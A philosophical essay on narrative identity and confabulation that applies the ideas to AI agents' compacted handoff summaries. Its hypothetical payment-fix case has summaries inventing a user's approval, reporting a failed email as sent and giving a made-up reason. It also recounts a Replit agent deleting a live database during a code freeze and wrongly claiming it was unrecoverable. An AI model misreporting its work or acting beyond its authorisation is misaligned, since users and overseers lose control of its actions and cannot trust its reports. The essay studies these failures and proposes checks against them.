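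Schechtman now largely accepts this argument. In the interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she distinguishes the basic person from the moral self. A basic person is a biological, psychological and social being, and someone with advanced dementia is still fully a basic person. A moral self understands herself as continuing over time and can answer for what she does. Only the moral self needs a narrative, and moral selfhood can be partial or diminished. So the office worker is the same individual who retired 20 years ago, whatever he says about yesterday, but it is unclear how far he can still answer for his past.

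Rau (2016), in *The Author, Not the Tale*, gives another reason why a story's content can't settle numerical identity. He went to Sheffield to study philosophy, but he might have gone to Manchester to study classics. His life story would then have been different, but the classics student would still have been him. Rau concedes that he and the narrative theorists may mean different things by "self". His argument leaves open the more interesting version of the third claim, that a narrative can determine someone's character and responsibilities.

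### The narrative self-constitution view

Schechtman set out her theory in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). In her terms, an amnesia victim who asks "Who am I?" is asking the reidentification question, while a confused adolescent who wants to know which values are really hers is asking the characterization question.

Philosophers had mostly connected four practical matters with the amnesic's question: survival, moral responsibility, concern for one's own future, and being owed compensation for an earlier loss. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman argues that these matters belong with the adolescent's question and that her narrative theory accounts for them.

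On this theory, people constitute themselves as persons by organising their experience according to an implicit narrative, without having to compose an autobiography. When Schechtman answered her interviewer's questions, for example, she understood herself as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career doing a familiar kind of work, and this affected what she wrote. An action or trait belongs to a person because her narrative includes it.

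Events in a narrative also get part of their meaning from the whole, and they differ in importance. Schechtman's example is a person who stops at a coffee shop on the way to work and meets her future partner there. If she misremembers what she ordered, nothing else in her story changes, but if she has invented the meeting, much of what she believes about her later life is probably wrong too. Theories that rely on chains of psychological connections lack this distinction, because every connection in them contributes in basically the same way.

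Schechtman puts two constraints on narratives that can constitute a person. Under the articulation constraint, the narrator must be able to explain parts of his story when appropriate, including why he acts and feels as he does. One of her examples is a man who treats his brother with hostility without realizing it. The hostility is part of his implicit narrative because it explains what he does, but Schechtman thinks it belongs to him less fully than the parts he can explain.

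The reality constraint requires the narrative to fit the basic facts of the person's life, such as where she was born, what she does for a living and whether she has children. Schechtman adds that people use these narratives to deal with one another, which also limits what they can contain. For example, an employer can't rely on an employee's promise if the employee thinks he works somewhere else.

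Confabulating patients usually meet the articulation constraint easily. The office worker can explain why he is tired and why he needs his briefcase, and Henry could explain how he came to have four children after four months of marriage. If anything, these patients produce explanations too readily. An account of identity must therefore rely almost entirely on the reality constraint to exclude their stories.

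### Errors of fact and errors of interpretation

For Schechtman, someone can make small factual errors in their self-narrative and still be a person. Rau reports that Schechtman distinguishes such errors from delusions partly by how people respond to contrary evidence. A woman who says she moved to Leeds in 1998 and then finds a lease dated 1999 will normally correct the date and go on with her story. A person with a delusion typically won't correct it, because the false belief determines how he interprets the evidence. Schechtman rejects a self-narrative that is delusional throughout, and counts one that is partly delusional as defective to that extent.

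This is a useful test for secondary confabulations, since Henry invented an adoption to explain away a contradiction. But it works only if somebody has the evidence. Rau points out that people with a delusional narrative can't tell from within that it is delusional, and that corrections of ordinary errors also come from outside. MG's story about visiting the hospital with a friend would have passed the test if nobody had known who brought him.

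Errors of interpretation are harder to identify. Schechtman observes that people who are depressed, suspicious, optimistic or angry might tell different stories about the same events. She thinks all these stories are comprehensible, and that it is usually misguided to argue about which is the most accurate. Two men who lose their jobs in the same round of layoffs could agree on every date and document, but one might see the loss as proof of his failure and the other as a lucky escape.

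But interpretation can turn into factual error. The suspicious man may begin by thinking that his manager never liked him, which is hard to check, and end by claiming that she forged his performance reviews. There is no obvious point at which his view of the dismissal stops being one of several reasonable interpretations.

Schechtman leaves the boundary vague for this reason, and because she thinks being a person in the narrative sense is a matter of degree. A precise limit on errors would have to separate people who are nearly alike and allow for everyone misremembering something. Rau complains that the constraint is vague enough to admit quite serious inaccuracies. That is true, but a fixed number of permitted errors would be worse, since errors differ so much in importance.

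Rau's own example shows why counting errors would be a mistake, since one central error can do more damage than many wrong dates. He describes a person who builds her self-narrative around a "recovered" memory of childhood abuse that never happened, and concludes that the whole narrative is false because its foundation is. That conclusion is too strong, because she may still be right about her schools, her jobs and her friends. But she may have broken with her parents because of that memory and explained every later failure by it.

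### Mr Thompson

The office worker has one stable false belief. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a more extreme case in "A Matter of Identity", a chapter of *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). His patient William Thompson, a former grocer with Korsakoff's syndrome, couldn't remember that he lived in a hospital. When Sacks visited in a white coat, Thompson took him for a customer at his deli, then for a kosher butcher, an old gambling friend and a mechanic from a Mobil station. The neurologist Pria Anand retells the story in Nautilus.

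The Marginalian (2026) summarises the chapter as the story of a man who invented countless narratives about who he was and what he had done. But in the scene Anand retells, much of the invention is about who Sacks was. Thompson may have thought of himself throughout as a grocer, which he had been. This fits the finding that confabulations often come from old habits, though most Korsakoff patients are much less inventive than Thompson.

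Sacks concluded from the case that each of us "constructs and lives" a narrative, and that this narrative is our identity. Schechtman begins her article with this remark. She calls the idea's popularity puzzling at first glance, because people's stories about themselves are so unreliable. People exaggerate their triumphs, forget their failures, or see themselves as victims in everything that happens to them. She then distinguishes needing a narrative from being whatever the narrative describes.

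Thompson's constant invention is some evidence that people need a story to deal with what is in front of them, but it is not evidence that any story will do. A man who takes his visitor for a customer and then for a gambling friend can't keep a promise to either, because a moment later he no longer believes he made it.

Thompson's case also shows a weakness in using willingness to revise as a test of ordinary error. He readily gave up each idea about Sacks, but replaced it with another false one. The test should also require that a person revises the story because of the evidence and then keeps the correction. On Schechtman's current view, Thompson was presumably the same basic person who had once run a deli, but with very little left of the moral self.

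### Can Sacks's case histories be trusted?

In December 2025, the journalist Rachel Aviv reported in The New Yorker that Sacks's unpublished journals and letters suggest he invented parts of his case histories. Nautilus describes an example from *Awakenings*, in which Sacks wrote that a patient named Leonard compared his frozen body to the caged panther in a poem by Rilke. Sacks's papers suggest that he was the one who identified with the panther, since he had used the same image of himself in a letter to a friend.

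The other example comes from the same book as Thompson's story. Sacks wrote that a woman he called Rebecca recovered from her grandmother's death, joined a theatre group and became "a complete person". His journals, which include transcripts of their conversations, suggest that she never joined a theatre group and that she told him she wished she had never been born. Sacks sent the book to his brother Marcus with a letter in which he called its contents "fairy tales" and "half-report, half-imagined".

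The changes to Rebecca's story are a good reason not to rely on details for which Sacks is the only source, particularly those that make a case neater, such as Thompson's rapid series of mistaken identities. Anand doesn't say, however, that Sacks invented Thompson or any particular detail of his case.

Anand also describes what Sacks did as more confabulation than conscious deception. It probably wasn't confabulation in the sense used here, or not entirely, because Sacks told his brother that the stories were partly imagined. He also wrote in his journals that he had given his patients some of his own powers and fantasies.

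Thompson is still useful as a thought experiment, because a philosopher can ask what Schechtman's theory implies about such a man even if he never existed. But the case needs support from elsewhere if it is to serve as evidence of what Korsakoff patients do. Anand mentions one older report, about a 19th-century Russian journalist with profound amnesia after years of heavy drinking. He believed he had written an article that he had barely begun to plan before he fell ill, and he described taking a trip the day before, when he had been too weak to leave his bed.

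### Dennett and Velleman on inventing oneself

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doesn't think there is an independent self for a story to get wrong. He compares the self to a centre of gravity. An engineer can calculate where a chair's centre of gravity is and predict whether the chair will tip over, but nobody will find it by taking the chair apart. Similarly, as Rau explains, Dennett holds that the self is a legitimate fiction, the central character of the stories a person tells, and that the person and those around them can talk about it usefully.

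If the journalist sincerely tells people he has finished his article when he hasn't, his self in Dennett's sense is a man who has finished it. Dennett can say the journalist is wrong about the article, because articles aren't fictional even if selves are. But it is less clear that Dennett can say the journalist is wrong about himself. Schechtman's reality constraint is meant to justify saying so.

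Rau mainly objects that Dennett leaves out the story's author. To tell a story about himself, a person must already have some self-awareness, a sense that certain experiences are his, and an ability to put events in order. Rau thinks these capacities are the self and the stories are among its products. On his account, amnesia or confabulation is a fault in one part of a system whose other parts may work normally, so a patient who invents a past still has a self, though a badly informed one.

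David Velleman modifies Dennett's theory by making the self the narrator. He says that people invent themselves, but that they really are the characters they invent because they act on their stories. If a woman tells herself she is about to go for a walk, she has a reason to go, and going makes the story true. Velleman thinks this works on a larger scale too, as people try to behave in ways that fit what they have said about themselves.

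This is plausible for intentions and perhaps for traits. L.B., the split-brain patient who guessed he was antisocial after a few thumbs-down, could make the guess true by avoiding people from then on. But it can't work for past events. If the journalist wrote the article today, it would still be false that he had written it before he fell ill. Similarly, someone can behave for years as though they had made a promise or an agreement, but that won't make it true that they did.

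Rau raises a different objection, that Velleman gives the narrator too much control. P.S.'s explanation of the shovel didn't move his hand, and the stocking shoppers didn't mention where the stockings lay when they explained their choices. The philosopher John Bickle concludes from such findings that people's inner narratives are outright fabrications. Rau thinks that goes too far, because people sometimes do identify the real cause, but he believes they can't tell by introspection when they have.

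### Can a biased story still be true?

The philosopher Mary Jean Walker accepts that evidence about memory and confabulation makes accurate self-narratives less likely, but she denies that it rules out true ones. People may sometimes give reasons they really had, even when those reasons didn't cause their actions. The split-brain patient who stood up on command and said he wanted a drink may have been thirsty. If so, his mistake was to think that thirst had made him stand.

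Walker also notes that the truth about an event can depend on what happens later. When a woman's first business fails, she can't yet know whether this is the end of her career or the start of a better one. If she describes the failure ten years later as the start of a better career, she is using information she didn't have at the time, and her description may be more accurate as a result. So a story that reinterprets the past doesn't necessarily distort it.

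These points defend interpretations and reasons but not invented events, because nothing that happens later can make it true that the office worker did the inventory yesterday. But if he has invented only the meaning of a real event, Walker's defence may apply to him as much as to anyone else.

Deciding what counts as reality is also a problem. In a later statement of the constraint, Schechtman refers to what people are generally accepted to know about the world and about persons. Walker raises the case of oppressed people who come to believe they are inferior by nature, which is false even if everyone around them believes it too. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and overlooks the interpretation needed to establish it. As a result, Plantikow argues, the theory wrongly denies full personhood to many people with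 psychiatric disabilities.

This objection is strongest for broad claims about what people are like. It is weaker for claims about specific events, such as whether a man went to his office on a given Tuesday, which someone could check with a colleague or a door log. Confabulations are usually claims about specific events.

### Living without a story

Galen Strawson rejects the assumption that a person needs a self-narrative. In *Against Narrativity*, he describes people he calls Episodic. They know that they are human beings with a long past, but they have little or no sense that their present self was there in that past or will be there in the future. Strawson says that he is one of them and that he has no sense of his life as a narrative.

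Strawson's testimony counts against the claim that everyone experiences life as a story. Rau argues that one genuine counterexample is enough, and that nobody is better placed than Strawson to say how he experiences his own life. Schechtman could reply that the narratives she has in mind are largely implicit, but Rau thinks that doesn't help. On Rau's view, if she requires people to conceive of their lives in narrative form, she can't dismiss what they say about how they conceive of them.

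Strawson doesn't think a story makes the self. On his view, an invented past would give someone false beliefs about the history of a human being without making their self false, and losing the story needn't mean losing selfhood. He also thinks that the more people recall and retell their lives, the more they risk moving away from the truth. Schnider's report of patients who remember things they had only talked about gives this worry some clinical support.

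Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, answer Strawson with the memoir of Elyn Saks, a professor of law who has schizophrenia. During psychotic episodes, Saks could not connect one moment to the next or tell delusion from reality. Mackenzie and Poltera think a really episodic life is like this, and Saks found it terrifying. They argue that Strawson can live well only because he has abilities that Saks lost, such as recognising past experiences as his own and acting on long-term plans.

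Saks's memoir is good evidence that people need some connection between past, present and future. It is less clear that they need a sense of having been the same self throughout. Strawson says he has no such sense about his past or future, which goes further than denying that his life is a story. But he remembers his past, and he holds that an Episodic person can still feel bound by promises and responsible for what they did earlier as a human being. Perhaps a grounded record of commitments and actions is enough for responsibility, even without a narrative or a feeling of having been there.

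### Are the constraints too strict?

Mackenzie and Poltera agree with Schechtman that a self-narrative needs a reality constraint, but they think she applies hers too rigidly. When Saks was ill, she often believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. Schechtman would dismiss this part of Saks's narrative as out of touch with reality. Mackenzie and Poltera distinguish the content of the delusion from the fact that Saks had it. She never killed anyone, so the killings can't help make her who she is. But she has had delusions of being a murderer, and she could form an accurate account of her life only when she included that fact.

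By this distinction, the office worker's story should leave out yesterday's inventory but include his tendency to think he is still at work. If he could say, "I sometimes believe I've been to the office, and I have to check," his self-narrative would be more accurate than one that left the episodes out. Saks managed something like this with medication, therapy and the help of friends. A patient who forgets the correction would find it much harder, though the treatment in Granada suggests that some people with severe memory problems can learn to doubt what comes to mind.

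Mackenzie and Poltera also think Schechtman confuses identity with autonomy, meaning the ability to govern one's own life. The man who is unaware of his hostility towards his brother can't reflect on it or decide whether to act on it, so he isn't autonomous in that respect. But the hostility may still be central to who he is. They therefore want weak requirements for identity and stronger ones for autonomy. A self-narrative can consist of conflicting fragments, but it has to give the person a sense of herself as an agent with a past and a future, and help her make sense of her experiences, including her illness.

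A confabulated story could well meet the first part of this standard, since the office worker sees himself as an agent with a past and a future. His story fails the second part because it keeps him from recognizing his illness.

Mackenzie and Poltera use a condition for autonomy from the philosopher John Christman. A desire, belief or commitment is a person's own if she wouldn't reject it, or feel alienated from it, after reflecting on how she came to have it. If the office worker learned that his sense of having to finish the inventory came from a routine that ended 20 years ago, he would presumably give it up. But he might look at the same history and still value being conscientious. An ungrounded report can therefore express a value that is the person's own, even if the particular obligation he infers from it has no basis.

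### A false self or a fading one

All these positions assume that a better-grounded story would be an improvement, but some patients may not have one. Lisa Bortolotti discusses such patients in *False selves and fading selves*. She cites research in which people with Alzheimer's disease who had lost memories of childhood and early adulthood gave vague answers to basic questions about themselves. Other patients confidently give false answers. One patient with brain damage, studied by Fotopoulou and colleagues, described his hospital stays as holidays at exclusive resorts.

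Bortolotti thinks confabulations can preserve a link between a patient's past and present. Patients may keep playing a role they know well, such as hospitable hostess, successful businessman or skilled chess player. Fotopoulou suggests confabulations help patients define themselves in time and in relation to the world. Challenging them may therefore not always be a good idea, although Bortolotti leaves open when a false self is preferable to a fading one.

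Whether a false story helps or harms a patient probably depends on what he does with it. A man who remembers a hospital as a resort may enjoy his afternoon more, and nobody is worse off. But the same belief could kill him if it leads him to refuse treatment. A patient's story about a career he never had also lacks the one clear benefit of the office worker's story, which reflects the work that he used to do.

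Patients may also avoid choosing between a false self and a fading one, because other people can remember for them. Schechtman points out that those who care for someone with dementia use his history, and their own history with him, to decide what to do on his behalf. A daughter can remember that her father hated hospitals, that he ran the accounts department for thirty years and that he is now retired. Her remembering doesn't restore his ability to answer for his past, but when he insists he is due at the office, she knows why he says so and that he can stay at home.

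## When a handoff summary stops grounding an agent's identity

The daughter can correct her father because she knows about his life independently of his story. Similarly, there is often a stored log of what the user asked an AI agent to do, which commands the agent ran and what they returned. Anyone with access to the log can compare a handoff summary with it. The two will almost always differ, because a summary leaves things out and rewords the rest. It is harder to decide which differences matter to the agent's identity.

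This section uses "identity" in a functional sense. An agent keeps its identity through a compaction if whatever continues from the summary can honour the agent's earlier commitments and answer for its earlier work. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that can move between models and servers, also uses the word functionally and makes no claim about consciousness or personhood.

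### Four questions about each entry

The following test is a synthesis. It combines the causal account of memory, Schechtman's reality constraint and the research on compaction, and nobody has tried it on a deployed agent. It consists of four questions about each entry in a summary:

1. Does the entry trace to a recorded event?
2. Would the summary have been different if the event had not occurred?
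3. Does the agent revise the entry when someone shows it the record?
4. Do any of the agent's commitments, or its responsibility for something, depend on the entry?

To trace an entry, someone has to find a matching passage in the log, roughly as Min and Chen's judge does before their program prunes a summary. But a match can be a coincidence, as it was with the office worker's true answer about yesterday. The test therefore also covers what the summary would have contained if the log had been different.

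This requires a thought experiment with a patient, because nobody can change what happened to the office worker yesterday. A researcher can run the experiment on an agent by changing one line of the log, running the compressor again and checking whether the summary changes. Compressors don't produce the same text every time, so she would need several runs with each version. She would also have to change any other lines that reveal the original event.

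The question about revision comes from Schechtman's way of telling ordinary mistakes from delusions. Language models complicate it because they often give in to a user who merely disagrees. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, imagines a model that correctly states that vaccines don't cause autism, then three turns later tells a user who believes they do that he may be right. Such an agent would give up true entries as readily as false ones. The tester should therefore sometimes contradict the agent without offering evidence, to see whether it keeps the true entries.

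A correction also has to carry over to later answers. In another of Natangelo's illustrations, a user rejects the model's suggestion of aspirin because he has an inherited enzyme deficiency that makes some drugs dangerous. The model drops the aspirin but doesn't apply his reason to its next proposal, an antibiotic that carries a warning for the same deficiency.

An entry in a handoff summary is a confabulation, in the functional sense, if the agent relies on it even though it has no source or doesn't depend on the source it seems to have. The commitments that depend on the entry show how much damage it could do, and the agent's response to the record shows how easily someone can repair that damage.

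### A morning's work in eight entries

Suppose a user and a coding agent are in the middle of a long conversation about her company's payment program. On Monday the log records the following:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The user asks the agent to correct wrong refund totals within two days, and to release nothing without her approval. |
| 09:20 | The agent opens the refund code and finds that it rounds each item before adding them up. |
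| 10:00 | The agent writes a first fix, which rounds each item more finely. |
| 10:10 | The first fix fails a test. |
| 10:30 | The agent writes a second fix, which adds the items and then rounds the total. |
| 11:00 | The agent runs the full set of tests on the second fix, and all 212 pass. |
| 11:10 | The agent emails the finance team about the change. The mail server returns an error and doesn't deliver the message. |

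The context window then fills, and the compressor replaces all of this with a summary that includes eight entries. Suppose also that a researcher has rerun the compressor on altered logs, and that someone has shown the agent the original log:

| Entry | Traces to a recorded event | Depends on that event | Agent revises it | Commitments depend on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The refund code rounded each item before adding them up." | Yes | Yes | No need | Yes, the repair | Ordinary narration (accurate) |
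| "I tried two fixes and kept the second." | Yes | Yes | No need | No | Ordinary narration (compressed) |
| "The fault was harder to fix than it looked." | Yes, the failed test | Yes | No need | No | Ordinary narration (interpretive) |
| "On Tuesday the user asked for a fix within two days." | Yes, on Monday | Yes | Yes | Yes, the deadline | Error (misdated) |
| "I told the finance team about the change." | Yes, the failed email | Only on the attempt | Yes | Yes, keeping finance informed | Error (attempted, reported as done) |
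| "I chose the second fix because it is easier to read." | Only the choice | No | Yes | No | Confabulation (invented reason) |
| "The user approved the release." | No | No | No | Yes, the release | Confabulation (invented event) |
| "All the tests passed." | Yes | No | No need | Yes, the release | Confabulation (invented but true) |

The compressed entry leaves out what the first fix was, so a successor might waste time trying it again, but any summary omits some details. The interpretive entry is a matter of opinion, and another agent might have described the same morning as routine. The entry still depends on what happened, because the compressor presumably would not have written it if the first fix had worked.

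The misdated entry shows that an error can do more harm than some confabulations. The agent now thinks it has until Thursday, but the user expects the repair by Wednesday. The entry is still an error rather than a confabulation, because her request produced it and the agent corrects the day when it sees the log.

The email to the finance team is the hardest entry to classify. The compressor wrote the entry because the agent had tried to send a message, but it would have written the same thing whether or not the message arrived. The agent therefore has reason to believe that it wrote to the team, but no reason to believe that the team knows. The entry seems best classed as an error because it stems from a real event, as does the summary that listed a script's unsaved results as complete. Someone who cared only about whether the finance team knew could reasonably call it a confabulation.

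Reasons are harder to trace than events, because a log of commands doesn't record the computation behind a choice. The failed test probably prompted the second fix, and a researcher could check this by restarting the agent at 10:10 with a passing result. If it then kept the first fix, readability probably wasn't why it had switched. Natangelo recounts a real example from July 2025, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze and later said it had been "panicking" over empty query results. Its users could verify the deletion, but a log of commands couldn't show whether the agent had panicked.

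Suppose someone shows the agent that the log contains no approval, and it replies that the user approved the release by phone, although it has no access to a phone. This reply is a secondary confabulation, and it makes the invented event harder to correct than the invented reason.

The entry about the tests is true and matches a line in the log, so a check for sources would accept it. But when the researcher changes the 11:00 result to three failures, the compressor still writes that all the tests passed. This does no harm on Monday, because the tests did pass. On a day when they fail, the compressor will write the same sentence and the agent will release the faulty code.

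None of the four questions requires a narrator. A researcher can find out whether an entry depends on an event, and whether the agent relies on it, without knowing who, if anyone, believes it. The questions therefore still apply if a language model has no narrator who could be sincere, though someone might object that none of these entries can then be a confabulation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a view that supports this objection, on which a model is a simulator that can produce a vast range of short-lived characters. The "I" in a summary is certainly odd, since the model call that wrote "I told the finance team" wasn't the one that tried to send the email.

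Beckmann and Butlin also think the simulator view underrates the stable assistant persona that training gives a model. They cite research suggesting that even a model's internal marking of claims as true or false varies with the persona it has adopted. If so, the model may have no separate opinion for the persona's statements to contradict.

### One invented entry and five commitments

By the afternoon, the agent has five open commitments in its summary. It plans to release the second fix on Wednesday, reissue the wrong refunds, write to the customers affected, add a permanent test for rounding, and tell the user by Wednesday how the repair is going. The table shows three versions of the case. Each has exactly one invented entry, and everything else in the summary is accurate:

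| Invented entry | What the log records | Commitments that lose their basis |
|---|---|---|
| "I chose the second fix because it is easier to read." | The first fix failed a test. | None |
| "The user approved the release." | The user has not replied. | Three: the release, the refunds and the letters |
| "The user asked me to repair the refund program." | The user asked only for an explanation of the wrong totals. | All five |

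The invented reason makes one line of the summary false, but the agent can carry on much as before. Its narrative has partly failed in the case of the invented approval, because it is about to do three things without permission but still has a correct account of whom it is working for, what she asked and how it repaired the code.

The invented request makes the whole narrative fail, even though the entries about files and tests are correct. The agent has no obligation to do anything on its list, and the list omits the one task it did take on, explaining the totals. The retired psychiatrist was in a similar position when she left therapy to see her patients. Her knowledge of psychiatry was real, but her plans for that day depended on the false belief that she worked at the clinic.

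This suggests that a summary can still ground an agent's identity if, after removing the ungrounded entries and everything that depends on them, enough remains to establish whom the agent is working for, what it has undertaken and what it has done about it. There is no sharp limit. Counting the remaining commitments gives only a rough idea, because a rule against releasing code without approval matters more than a letter to customers, and losing the rule damages the agent's narrative more than the count would show.

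A narrative could also fail without one central invention, if each commitment depended on a separate small one. Commitments tend to appear in the parts of a summary with the weakest support. In Min and Chen's test, up to 38.7% of decisions and to-dos had no source, and the figure was 54.9% in the first summary of a run. But many of these entries were plans rather than claims about the past, so the figures don't show that ordinary summaries are close to failing.

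### Can acting on an invented commitment make it real?

If Velleman is right that people become the characters they invent by acting on their stories, an agent might do the same with its commitments. An Air Canada case, which Natangelo also discusses, gives this idea some support. In November 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was arranging travel after his grandmother's death, that he could book immediately and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held it liable and ordered it to pay him 812 Canadian dollars.

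The chatbot invented the policy, but what it told Moffatt created a real obligation. The tribunal's decision didn't make it true that the policy had existed in 2022. The tribunal also rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, so the airline owed the debt.

The same distinction applies to the refunds. If the agent writes to customers promising refunds by Friday, the customers have a fair claim on the company. The promise belongs in the next summary because the agent really made it, but the user still hasn't approved anything. An accurate entry would include both facts, for example "I promised customers refunds by Friday, relying on an approval that I can't find in the log."

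### Identity in the weights or the character

A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can't determine which agent made a commitment, because the same weights run in many conversations at once. Only one of those conversations included a user's request to correct the refund totals within two days. This weakens another objection, that a false history can't damage an agent's identity because the identity lies elsewhere, such as in the weights, which no summary changes. Some designers also keep everything specific to an agent outside the model. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent whose identity depends entirely on text that a program adds to the model's input, including a document about her values, voice and relationships.

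Beckmann and Butlin argue that a better candidate for a mind is the virtual instance, the model as it runs on a single conversation. As the model processes each token, it stores internal results that later tokens can draw on. In Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 such connections to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). Some of these connections carry something like an intention. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it wrote the line's first word.

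These states can survive a move to another server. The new server usually rebuilds them by running the same transcript through the same model, which gives almost identical results. After compaction, however, most of the transcript is no longer there to run. If Beckmann and Butlin are right about what connects one moment of a conversation to the next, an unfinished plan from the earlier work can then reach the later agent only in words, through the summary or the few messages the program kept. Their view therefore makes the summary more important to the agent's continuity, even though the summary can pass on an invented plan in the same way as a real one.

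The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is a lasting individual even without compaction. He thinks the transcript and the shared weights link successive steps too weakly to make one, and he calls the impression of a single conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion". If he is right, a false summary doesn't damage anyone's identity in a deep sense, but the user would still need to know whether the system releasing her code was following her instructions.

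Character is a more appealing candidate, since people often recognise an AI system by its manner. But according to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), people can recognise an AI's character without reidentifying an individual. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, likewise lists a stable "personality frame" (an agent's basic reasoning capacities, preferences and higher-order goals) separately from the continuity of its beliefs and intentions over time. The invented approval doesn't change the agent's character, and a conscientious agent may be especially likely to release the code on Wednesday because it believes that it said it would and that it has permission.

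### When a log counts as a check

The log seems a better basis for the agent's identity, because it contains the true history even if the summary is bad. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* disagrees, at least about the transcript that a model provider keeps. It argues that an agent's identity, memory and unfinished work persist when the agent commits them to durable storage. That storage would preserve them through a change of model or server, but it would also preserve the invented approval.

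Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish between parts of an agent's identity that are merely stored and parts that are active. A rule about privacy, for example, is active only if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next output. A log that nothing opens is merely stored, which is why having a log isn't enough. The log may later help the user establish what the agent did, but it has no influence on Wednesday's release, just as the retirement date in an old personnel file has no influence on a man looking for his briefcase.

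Suppose two agents have the same summary, including the invented approval. The first agent's release tool searches the log for a message from the user, finds none and stops until she replies. The second agent's tool releases the code on request. The line about the approval is equally ungrounded in both, but only the second agent acts on it. How the compressor came to write a line determines whether it is a confabulation, but whether the agent's identity is grounded depends on the whole system, including what happens between reading the line and acting on it.

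An agent with a working check has an advantage over a Korsakoff patient because it can retrieve the exact message, and a correction can stay in its summary for as long as later compactions preserve it. The patient can't look up what he did yesterday, and if his daughter tells him, he may soon forget. The patients who learned to doubt their memories in the Granada trial had to do the checking themselves, but a program can check an agent's summary even if nothing in it looks doubtful.

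We have less reason to expect agents to consult their logs without such a program. In the comparison of compaction methods on long tasks, saving the full earlier context to a file did not consistently improve results, although the tasks may have been too forgiving for it to matter. The Replit agent at first claimed that nobody could restore the deleted database, although Replit had offered one-click restoration for months.

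Opening the log has a drawback too. Perrier and Bennett point out that retrieved text can push other parts of an agent's identity out of a limited context window, or draw attention away from them. An agent that loaded its entire log to look for the approval could lose track of the deadline. A narrow search just before an action that is hard to undo seems more sensible than constant rereading. The log may also be incomplete, for instance if the user told a colleague in a meeting that she approved. If the search finds nothing, the agent should therefore ask her rather than conclude that she refused.

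An accurate text doesn't guarantee a stable identity either. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates a fault in an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software supplied Paul's persona on the first turn, but on later turns it sent the conversation history and left out the persona and some of the instructions. When researchers reconstructed the situation and asked who was speaking, some of the replies were "I'm Claude". This could happen even if everything in the history was true.

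### Three proposals for testing or protecting identity

Researchers have made several proposals about identity in AI agents, and the invented approval is a useful case to try on them. The most demanding is Natangelo's Narrative Continuity Test, a conceptual framework without a scoring procedure. It has five requirements, all of them necessary:

- The system remembers important facts and when it learned them.
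- Its goals survive changes of topic and pressure from the user.
- It notices and corrects its own errors, and the corrections last.
- Its style and its positions stay stable unless it explains a change.
- It keeps to its declared role.

Natangelo compares current assistants to Korsakoff patients. He also distinguishes continuity from repetition. A model is continuous in his sense only if its earlier commitments constrain what it does later, so a model that starts afresh each time isn't continuous even if it always behaves identically.

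The agent with the invented approval could come close to passing. It pursues its goal, keeps its style and role, and acts on what it takes to be its past commitments. It fails the memory requirement, since the approval never happened, but a tester who had only the summary couldn't tell. Looking for contradictions wouldn't expose the error either, because the approval is consistent with everything else the agent has. Natangelo recommends that a persistent agent have an actively maintained record of its commitments, with a history of changes that people can audit. The audit would help here, but without it, such a record would make a false commitment more binding.

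Perrier and Bennett consider agents that describe themselves consistently but don't act accordingly. Suppose an agent has two rules, to release by Wednesday and to ask before releasing. A tester divides its activity into four periods and records which rules are active at each step. Each rule is active at some point in every period, but both are active at the same step in only one period. The weak persistence score is the share of periods in which every rule is active at least once, which is 4/4, or 1. The strong score is the share in which all the rules are active at the same step, which is 1/4, or 0.25.

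This agent could answer correctly about either rule and still release the code without asking, because only the deadline was active when it acted. The strong score can never exceed the weak one, and limited space can reduce it to zero. If the context has room for 1,000 tokens of rules and each rule takes at least 50, at most 20 can be active together, so an agent with 21 rules would have a strong score of zero. Perrier and Bennett have not yet measured these scores in real agents.

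They also use the word "grounding", but for the link between what an agent says about itself and its present state, rather than between a report and a past event. In their example, an agent claims never to store personal data while its memory module saves every conversation. An invented approval that is in the context at the moment of release, along with the deadline and the agent's role, would count as fully active and could get a perfect strong score. Their scores measure whether commitments operate together, so they complement the four questions, which test whether the agent ever made those commitments.

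*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* proposes a way to protect an agent's identity more than it tests one. It draws on Sacks's description of Jimmie G., a Korsakoff patient whose experience kept returning to 1945 but who still responded to music and took part in religious services, and infers that human identity has several anchors. To give an agent the same resilience, it proposes six files. The files would hold the agent's values, a record of its interactions, its working procedures, what matters most to it, its relationships, and markers for checking that its behaviour hasn't drifted. Only the first two files exist so far.

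The paper includes a formula for how much continuity survives the loss of one file. If the lost file contributed a share *w*, and its loss weakens the other files by a total of *d*, at least 1 − *w* − *d* remains. If *w* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.1, at least half would remain. But the formula assumes that the files contribute largely independently, which nobody has tested. It also covers only missing files, so it doesn't apply to a file that contains an invented approval and still guides the agent.

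For that problem, the paper suggests that corruption in one file would show up as an inconsistency with the others. Comparing the files might expose the invented request if the relationships file recorded that the user wanted only an explanation, but it would probably miss the invented approval, which is compatible with the agent's values, procedures and relationship with the user. The record of interactions would be more useful, because the software adds to it after every exchange and it could serve as the log. However, if the same compressor writes several files, they may all contain the approval, and comparing them will make it look better supported than it is.
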